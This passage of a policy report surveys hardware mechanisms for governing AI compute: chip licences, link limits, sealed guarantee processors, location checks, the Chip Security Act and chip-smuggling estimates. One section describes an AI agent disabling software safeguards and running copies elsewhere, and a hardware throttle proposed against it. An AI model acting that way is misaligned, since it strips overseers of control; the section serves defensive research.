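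The authority would have to guard its private keys against loss as well as theft, because if someone destroyed every copy, every chip that depends on them would permanently stop working. Petrie suggests storing backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Licences could last for days so that a network failure wouldn't immediately stop a data centre.

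### Limits on the links between chips

Training a frontier model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed. A regulator could therefore let each chip work freely but limit how many can work together.

In one version, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips, called a pod, which recognise each other by their keys. The chips exchange data at full speed within the pod but only slowly with chips outside it. One proposal from a US Commerce Department consultation would limit outside traffic to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 over the H100's fast links.

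O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips and exchanges data with only a limited number of them. The regulator can change that limit with a signed order. If someone connects too many chips, the extra ones get no data. Encryption could enforce this, since a chip without the right key couldn't read what the others send. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing capacity.

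To get around link limits, an evader may need to defeat the controls on only a few chips. Separate pods could each train a copy of the model and use the compromised chips to share a summary of what each copy had learned. Training methods that need little communication would make this easier. Chip failures, which are common in large clusters, are also a problem because a pod limited to its original chips can't take replacements.

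Ansari rates link-speed limits built into the chip as speculative. Nobody has published a calculation showing which speed would prevent frontier training without hindering ordinary scientific computing, so a regulator wouldn't know where to set the limit.

### A separate processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which grew out of an idea by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), describes a separate "compliance processor" that instructions pass through before they reach the AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, later commissioned a longer study.

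In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through this processor to reach the chip, so it can observe the work, repeat a random sample of the calculations to check whether the chip did what its owner declared, and block anything the rules forbid.

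The guarantee processor signs its conclusions with its own private key. It could certify, for example, that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. This would be especially useful to rival governments, which may want proof of each other's restraint but don't want to reveal their best work.

The rules arrive as firmware updates. The processor accepts an update only if enough members of a named group have signed it, say four governments out of five. The group could also be just the owner, but then the system can prove what the owner did without being able to force the owner to do anything. To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the processor could block the chip after three months without an update.

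If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the private key, so the chip can no longer sign reports. The response could also destroy the chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The designers keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Building the enclosure is difficult. It has to keep intruders out while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. It also makes repairs harder, since a technician replacing a broken part can trigger a sensor much as an attacker would. A false alarm could destroy an expensive chip in the middle of a training run. Designers can simplify the enclosure by putting a whole rack inside it, but then something inside is more likely to need repair, and an attacker who gets in reaches many chips at once.

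Users would also have to trust that the guarantee processor isn't spying on them. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency presented it as a security device, but it had a built-in back door for officials. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let inspectors take apart a random sample of chips to check that they match it. This is a sensible precaution, but inspectors would also need access to the factory.

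Even a perfectly engineered guarantee processor can't determine what people will do with a result. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

### Which designs are ready

Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and identified 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each one by its most advanced publicly described version. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version exists but a secure one doesn't.

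| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no new science | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software-based location checks |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, off-switches, attestation that withstands hostile governments |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' keys to start, link limits built into chips |

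The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Domestic regulators can do a lot with the records that cloud companies already keep, but rival states need mechanisms that work without trust, and most of those are only proposals. Physical inspection is an important exception because it ranks high for treaties and is ready now. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

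Ansari also compares three ways to build a meter. Petrie's scattered blocks are hard to defeat because there are so many of them, but they have no protective case. A FlexHEG processor is easier to protect because everything important is in one place. However, a single successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. The third and cheapest option is to reuse the counters that chips already have, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and owners can reach them through the firmware.

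Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. This seems right, but it means the meters available soonest would work best on the companies that are already easiest to regulate.

Some components have already been built. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, and two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using existing secure processors to produce signed records of how a model was trained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic from outside the chips, which would give inspectors raw evidence of what a declared cluster did but wouldn't help them find an undeclared one. The paper also cites Happel's 2026 work on tamper-proof enclosures. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that existing hardware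 can help protect a model's weights from theft, although most chips lack full governance functions.

According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the full FlexHEG design or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. Claims about their security therefore rest on analysis and on experience with smaller devices.

### Why chips already sold escape

Ansari takes the timeline from a 2024 study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years. If the companies had started when Ansari's survey came out, enough of the chips would have come into use by some point between late 2031 and early 2034.

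Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range with a different method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Both ranges are measured from when the manufacturers begin serious work. AI might speed up the design stage, but factories would still need time to make the chips, and owners would still have to replace working equipment.

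Nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip, so every chip sold in the meantime lacks the new functions. Calling these older chips "displaced" can also be misleading. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 20 million H100-equivalents when the new chips go on sale, about the level at the end of 2025, and doubles every ten months. Four years later the stock will be about 560 million, and the old chips will make up less than 4% of it, too little to compete at the frontier. But all 20 million will still exist, apart from those that have broken down, and the example of a 10^26 run needed only 29,000.

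New chips could therefore eventually give regulators control over the largest projects, but not over every project of a given size. If some fixed amount of compute is enough for a dangerous system, old chips remain a problem even after they fall behind the frontier.

Retrofits could cover some of the gap. Petrie and Aarne think the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is the most promising part to replace, because other companies can make it and it already handles the traffic between servers. Seals and cameras could make existing servers tamper-evident within one to three years. Petrie and Aarne suggest a project costing $10 million to $100 million, which could produce a working system in two to four years if integration proved easy.

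A firmware update would be faster still, but the manufacturer has to sign it and the owner has to be willing to install it. Large cloud companies would probably comply if the law required it. A smuggler with a warehouse of older chips would install neither the update nor a new network card.

### Slowing down a model that resists control

The designs so far treat the chip's owner as the possible rule-breaker. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), published in July by a group at Princeton University, assumes that the adversary may instead be the AI model itself, running as an agent with broad access to the computer. Such a model might be able to change its own code and disable any safeguard written in software, so the design puts the control in circuits that no software can reach.

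The design slows the chip down instead of turning it off. A shutdown would interrupt other users' work on the same machine, and operators may be reluctant to order one when they only suspect a problem. A gradual control lets them respond in proportion to their suspicion.

An AI chip depends on a steady supply of data from memory, so the design restricts that supply with four controls. Three affect the cache, a store of data on the chip that all its cores share. One reduces the cache's size, another delays the data it sends, and the third limits how often it can send data. The fourth control restricts access to the smaller memory inside each core.

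Ma and Forzani tested the controls in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Increasing the cache's response time eightfold slowed text generation by 80% but prompt processing by only 3%. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80% and text generation by 3%. An operator who wanted to slow both would therefore need more than one control.

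Each control needs at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on such a chip. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. The overhead is low partly because the design reuses methods that chip designers already know, so a manufacturer could probably adopt it more easily than FlexHEG.

But an 80% slowdown only makes a task take five times as long. That could give people time to investigate a model slowly working its way through a network. It would do much less against one that needs only a few minutes, and nothing against a copy running on other chips. The design also doesn't specify how anyone would notice the bad behaviour. Ma and Forzani suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed signal to trigger the slowdown, which would again require somebody to guard a key.

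They also assume that nobody can alter the circuits. This is reasonable when the adversary is a program, but it doesn't cover an owner who helps the program.

### An owner who has the chip in hand

An owner with unlimited time, money and physical access is the hardest adversary for all these designs. Most commercial chip security protects owners from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker. Researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses in commercial secure processors, including some from leading manufacturers.

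Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid paperwork or fees will mostly look for mistakes in the software, which good engineering can fix. Well-funded criminals may attack some chips physically. States have specialised laboratories and could probably defeat the protection on any particular chip, but doing this to thousands of them would be slow and expensive. A state that controls a factory or part of the design process would do better to build a weakness into every chip from the start.

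The best existing enclosures protect small processors that hold banking keys and similar secrets. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the main American standard, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They nevertheless think that governments could probably get into the best current enclosures. It is unclear how much this would cost per chip, which affects how many chips an attacker could afford to break into. At $100,000 per chip, breaking into 29,000 chips would cost $2.9 billion, but someone who needed only five would spend $500,000.

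For this reason, Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. Nuclear inspectors already work this way, putting seals on equipment and checking whether anyone has broken them.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose an owner has tampered with a tenth of the chips in a data centre, and inspectors choose 50 at random and always recognise tampering. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is:

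1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

If the owner has altered only one chip in a thousand, the chance falls to about 5%. Tamper evidence therefore suits licences and meters, where an evader has to alter nearly every chip in a large run. It suits link limits less well, because a few altered chips may be enough to connect the rest.

Tamper evidence also works only if inspectors can get in and the owner fears being caught. A government that has decided to break an agreement openly can expel the inspectors and work on the chips without time pressure. An enclosure that destroys the chip is meant for this case, but it would have to withstand a state laboratory, and nobody has shown that one can. Until someone does, these designs can make large-scale cheating visible and expensive, but they can't be relied on to stop a determined state from using chips it already holds.

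### If the signatures fail

All these designs also depend on the mathematics behind digital signatures. An attacker who could work out a regulator's private key from its public key could sign licences that every chip would accept. No enclosure would prevent this, because the chip would be working as designed.

Petrie includes breaking the signature scheme among the attacks that a designer has to plan for. A government might know of a weakness in a scheme and keep it secret, and quantum computers might eventually break the schemes in common use.

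A weakness in one signature scheme doesn't necessarily affect others. But a chip may be in use for years, and its designers can't be sure that the scheme they choose will stay secure that long.

A chip with a single signature scheme built into its circuits would be especially vulnerable if that scheme were broken, because replacing the scheme would mean replacing the chip. FlexHEG's owners can install new firmware instead. However, its guarantee processor accepts new firmware based on a signature check, so a new scheme would have to be installed before anyone could forge an update.

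To guard against such a failure, Petrie recommends putting several kinds of security block on the same chip. Some would use different signature schemes, including ones designed to resist quantum computers. Others would share a secret key with the authority. A few would use no cryptography and would instead store 10,000 secret bits each, and a valid licence would have to contain the bits that the block requested. The chip can't work properly without all its blocks, so someone who broke one scheme would still need licences for the rest.

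Mixing the types of block has two drawbacks. Unlike a block that only checks signatures, a block with a shared key or a list of secret bits holds a secret worth stealing, and the authority has to keep a copy of that secret for every such block on every chip. The blocks without cryptography also become less secure over time, because each licence reveals some of their bits. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker could guess a valid one in about a year.

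## Studies and first use of chip location checks

A location check requires much less of a chip than a licence or a meter does. The chip only has to answer a message quickly and prove its identity, and recent AI chips already hold keys that can prove it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia could add the function with a firmware update, because the chips can already communicate. If so, location checks could be in use years before any design that needs new circuits.

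Governments mainly want them for enforcing export controls. An American official can stop a shipment addressed to China, but has no reliable way to find out whether chips sold to a company in Malaysia are still there a year later. Smugglers have taken advantage of this to divert hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

### How a quick reply limits the distance

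The leading method is ping-based verification. A ping is a short message that a computer sends to see how long the answer takes. Here the sender is a landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, and the check works as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to check the signature, which shows which chip replied.
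4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The message has to travel out and back, so:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. It is probably much closer, because the chip takes time to sign the reply and cables rarely run straight.

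Congestion, an indirect cable route or a deliberate pause can only lengthen the delay, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the landmark, as long as the chip's key is still secret, but a slow reply is very little evidence of where the chip is.

This makes pings better at ruling places out than at finding a chip. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away and the Chinese mainland is farther, so a chip in either place would take at least 19 milliseconds to reply, and a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds can't be in either. The check is much harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and even a chip elsewhere in the city might take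 longer if the network sent its traffic by an indirect route. More landmarks help, because each quick reply sets a maximum distance from that landmark, and the chip has to be within all of them.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats these as separate problems. It recommends adding the simpler check, that a chip is outside the restricted countries, as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere still has unsolved difficulties, including where to put the landmarks. IAPS compares three families of methods:

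| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The chip reports its own position, for example from GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Easy to falsify; satellite signals may not reach inside a data centre |
| The chip reports which radio transmitters are nearby | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public networks; usually needs an antenna |
| Landmarks time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise; needs secure servers in many places |

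IAPS prefers the least precise method because an export-control officer usually needs to know which country a chip is in rather than which building, and cares more about whether the owner could have faked the location than about precision.

### Pings backed by inspectors

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It covers pings and other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and visits by inspectors. It judges each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that pings and physical inspections are the most feasible.

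An inspector can see that a chip is in its rack, but has to visit again to find out whether it is still there. A server can ping a chip repeatedly at almost no cost, so pings become more economical than visits as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore recommends a centralised ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

As a hypothetical example, suppose American companies have sold chips to 1,000 sites abroad, and 20 of those sites have secretly sent them on to China. The ping system flags 18 of the 20 but, because of network problems, also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 honest sites. Inspectors then visit 67 sites instead of 1,000, and more than a quarter of their visits uncover smuggling, though they miss the two smugglers that the system didn't flag. Officials who relied on the pings alone would accuse almost three honest buyers for every smuggler.

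The system also needs a record of where each chip should be. CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing this, even when a chip changes hands several times, because each buyer might otherwise assume that the next one was keeping track. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET also proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, since a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest in reporting that its customers smuggle them.

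Mobile phones offer a partial precedent. IAPS points out that every phone sends a unique number when it joins a network, and the network can refuse phones reported stolen. But a stolen phone is useless to most thieves without a network, whereas an AI data centre can run without an outside connection.

### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is about the price of 40 H100s. CSET is less optimistic and calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

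IAPS's estimate shows that the technology is cheap, but not that enforcement would be. The estimate is plausible for what it covers, since a landmark can be an ordinary server and one network of landmarks can serve many chips. However, CSET's recommended system also needs inspectors. At an illustrative $10,000 a visit, the 67 visits in the example would cost $670,000, and officials would have to keep making such visits every year. Someone would also have to maintain the record of chips and deal with buyers who dispute a result.

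Even if location checks cost many times more, the expense would be small compared with the trade they protect. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example of a large training run cost about $725 million. Cost is therefore a weak reason to reject the checks, but it is harder to judge how much they achieve.

### Shortcomings that the debate has neglected

CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but finds that the checks have significant shortcomings, which limit their net value and have received too little attention.

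One limit of these checks is their precision. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which draws on a report by Tech Times. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to a ping's round trip. A check this coarse can show that a chip hasn't left Malaysia but can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, so it would miss a sale of chips to a firm across the street.

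According to the same account, attackers with enough resources could also falsify a chip's location. IAPS expects that moderately skilled opponents could interfere with ping-based checks, though it thinks a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most groups other than governments. The checks are therefore likely to work better against a smuggling business, which needs to keep its costs down, than against a state.

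Location checks depend heavily on the chip's private key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel note that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key, and propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. In small-scale tests, their method identified the right chip up to 100% of the time. It would have to distinguish among millions of chips, and keep doing so as they age, before a regulator could rely on it.

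A missing response is also hard to interpret. IAPS treats a chip as suspicious if it stops reporting or its usual response time suddenly changes. But a chip may stop reporting because it has broken down, and a rerouted cable can change the response time of one that hasn't moved. Some lawful data centres also stay off the internet for security. Inspectors can visit these if they know the address, but they have no address for a smuggled chip that never responds, so the check shows only that it is missing.

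### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before shipping them, and to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to one year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.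 It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Act wouldn't require pings, which are one option.

The requirement would probably be met through software and inspections, because it sets a one-year deadline and relies on existing techniques, while new circuits would take several years. As worded, it also seems to exclude chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner, so it would do little about the existing stock.

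Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the deadline is too long and points out that "periodic" audits needn't be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. The second criticism is more persuasive, because an audit the owner can predict is weak evidence of where the chips are for the rest of the year. But Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so the Act had a much better chance of passing this way than alone. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December.

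As of 9 December 2026, the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the bill becomes law that month with the committee's deadline unchanged, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The bill would also bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H100's.

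The Act's supporters include both AI safety campaigners and conservatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* presents it as a way to keep chips from foreign adversaries, and the fund stresses that companies, not the government, would show where their chips are. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the Act for letting companies choose their own method. Companies may have less freedom than this suggests, because Rehman reads the March text as leaving the choice to Commerce.

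### Whether manufacturers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

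Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Still, his account fits what Nvidia has done since. The company already had a tool that could indicate which country a chip was in, and later that month it announced that some customers would have to use it.

The industry association's claim that the checks are "untested" is stronger than its claim that they are "infeasible". Sending a ping and checking a signature is ordinary engineering, but nobody has shown how well the checks work against smugglers who know about them. CSET itself recommends a trial period in which companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one.

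### The dispute over back doors

Nvidia has campaigned against built-in controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Act explicitly forbids such things. This overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause doesn't ban these mechanisms. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

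Beijing's objections are broader. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. According to Schneier, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. When lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence bill a year later, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

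A ping reveals a chip's rough distance but doesn't disable the chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the ping doesn't expose the data the chip is processing. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can verify, rather than as one-sided surveillance.

But the same IAPS study also discusses "region locking", in which a chip disables itself if it can't verify its location. This would make a location check something like the expiring licences described earlier. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry that region locking may come later, even if the Act doesn't require it. Beijing would probably object even if everyone trusted the technology, because the checks are meant to find chips that have reached China and would therefore threaten Chinese buyers.

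Some American critics also think the checks could make chips less secure. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* argues that the Act would create an "attack surface" and that routing it through the defence bill has inhibited debate. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly argued when the bill first appeared that tracking wasn't yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. The security worry is reasonable, because any new software on a chip can contain flaws, but a program that can only sign a random number gives an attacker little to exploit.

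### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has made the first large-scale use of location checks. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). By then he was facing questions about several alleged cases, including one involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

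Between those statements, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors the power use, temperature and health of chips in data centres. It can also estimate their location from the data that servers report and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The service was useful to honest owners, but customers could originally choose whether to install it, and smugglers had no reason to do so.

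On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. These companies mainly rent out AI chips, unlike large companies such as Amazon that also sell many other services. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. This resembles the combination CSET recommends, except that the chip seller runs the system.

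Making the tool a condition for customers gives Nvidia a reason to ask about chips that don't report. If a neocloud has agreed to report on 5,000 chips and only 3,000 appear, Nvidia can ask about the other 2,000. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no start date, no list of the chips covered and no penalty for companies that refuse. A smuggler could also avoid the requirement by buying through a company that isn't a neocloud.

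Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement. That is a small number beside the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, even allowing for newer chips that each count as more than one H100. The tool's signed proof of a chip's identity works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. For H100s and other older chips, auditors have to rely more on what the owner's software reports.

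### A chip in the right place

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, which is one of the limits CSET identified, according to Voltgrid News. Cloud companies rent out chips over the internet, so a customer in China can use a chip that stays in Malaysia. Export controls on hardware were designed for products that people must possess to use, which stopped being true of AI chips once remote rental became common.

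The Commerce Department has responded with new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules particularly concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Enforcing them requires identifying who is behind each rental account. A landmark server can't help with that, and a customer hiding behind a shell company is harder to find than a warehouse full of chips.

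Location checks also don't show what the chips are doing. This gap is tolerable for export controls, because having a chip in a forbidden country breaks the rules whatever it is used for. A safety rule for superintelligence would govern the computation itself, and would have to apply in permitted countries too, including the United States, where the Act requires no checks. Inspectors could use pings to decide which buildings to visit and to notice when a large group of chips disappears. But 29,000 chips in an approved data centre in Malaysia could train a forbidden model while passing every location check.

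## Records and estimates of where restricted chips go

Officials have so far had almost no signed location data for AI chips abroad. The public knows about diverted chips from court papers, reporters' interviews with brokers and sellers, and estimates that combine the two. Nearly all of this information concerns chips diverted to China.

### Changes in the rules since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
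| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports to China of all AI chips above certain performance limits |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the limits and covers more chips |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
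| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts to consider licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access by Chinese companies and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

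Each change altered what counted as smuggling, most visibly with the H20. China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between their launch in 2024 and the ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, after the ban cut off this supply. The ban may not explain all of that trade, because buyers most wanted Nvidia's B200, which is much faster than the H20.

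Under the November 2026 rule, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is headquartered in the United States. The rule also abolishes the export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Finished models therefore no longer face export controls like those on chips.

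### Two ways to estimate the smuggling

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. If the true figure is 1.6 million, smuggling supplied most of China's AI compute.

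Nobody counted the smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI reasoned that a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain (diversion) and then reach a buyer in China (resale), so it estimated the number of chips at each stage separately. It used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values for every uncertain quantity to show how widely the estimates vary.

The diversion estimate starts from a database of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The database leaves out attempts known to have failed. The model reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

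The resale estimate relies on counts of vendors inside China, where selling restricted American chips isn't illegal. Reporters can find these vendors because the vendors want customers to find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Following an earlier study by CNAS, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of the ranges for 2024, would sell 120,000 chips a year.

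Epoch AI raises the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban, when one reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It also adds about a fifth for chips that users import without going through a vendor. This method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The result is still closer to the resale figure, which is the higher of the two. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and one very high draw is enough to make an average high, so the median of the averages is above the average of the two medians.

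Averaging also narrows the interval, which is less convincing. That would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but both rely partly on the same investigations and probably count some of the same chips. If those investigations are misleading, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and the real uncertainty is greater than the published range.

### How much depends on the detection rate

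The largest source of uncertainty in estimates of chip diversion is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Without a direct measurement, Epoch AI assumes this share is about 25%, partly by a reasonable analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

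Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the range, giving a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are almost identical, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate.

A rough calculation shows how much the detection rate matters. If the total is 530,000 and a quarter of it has come to light, the detected part that really reached China is about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives:

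| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Epoch AI says the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between 10% and 80%. The resale estimate helps a little because it also points to several hundred thousand without using the detection rate. Still, it is much less certain that smuggling supplied a third of China's compute than that it supplied a substantial amount.

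### Earlier estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with two other estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, extended their work to 2025. The figures below are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
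| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
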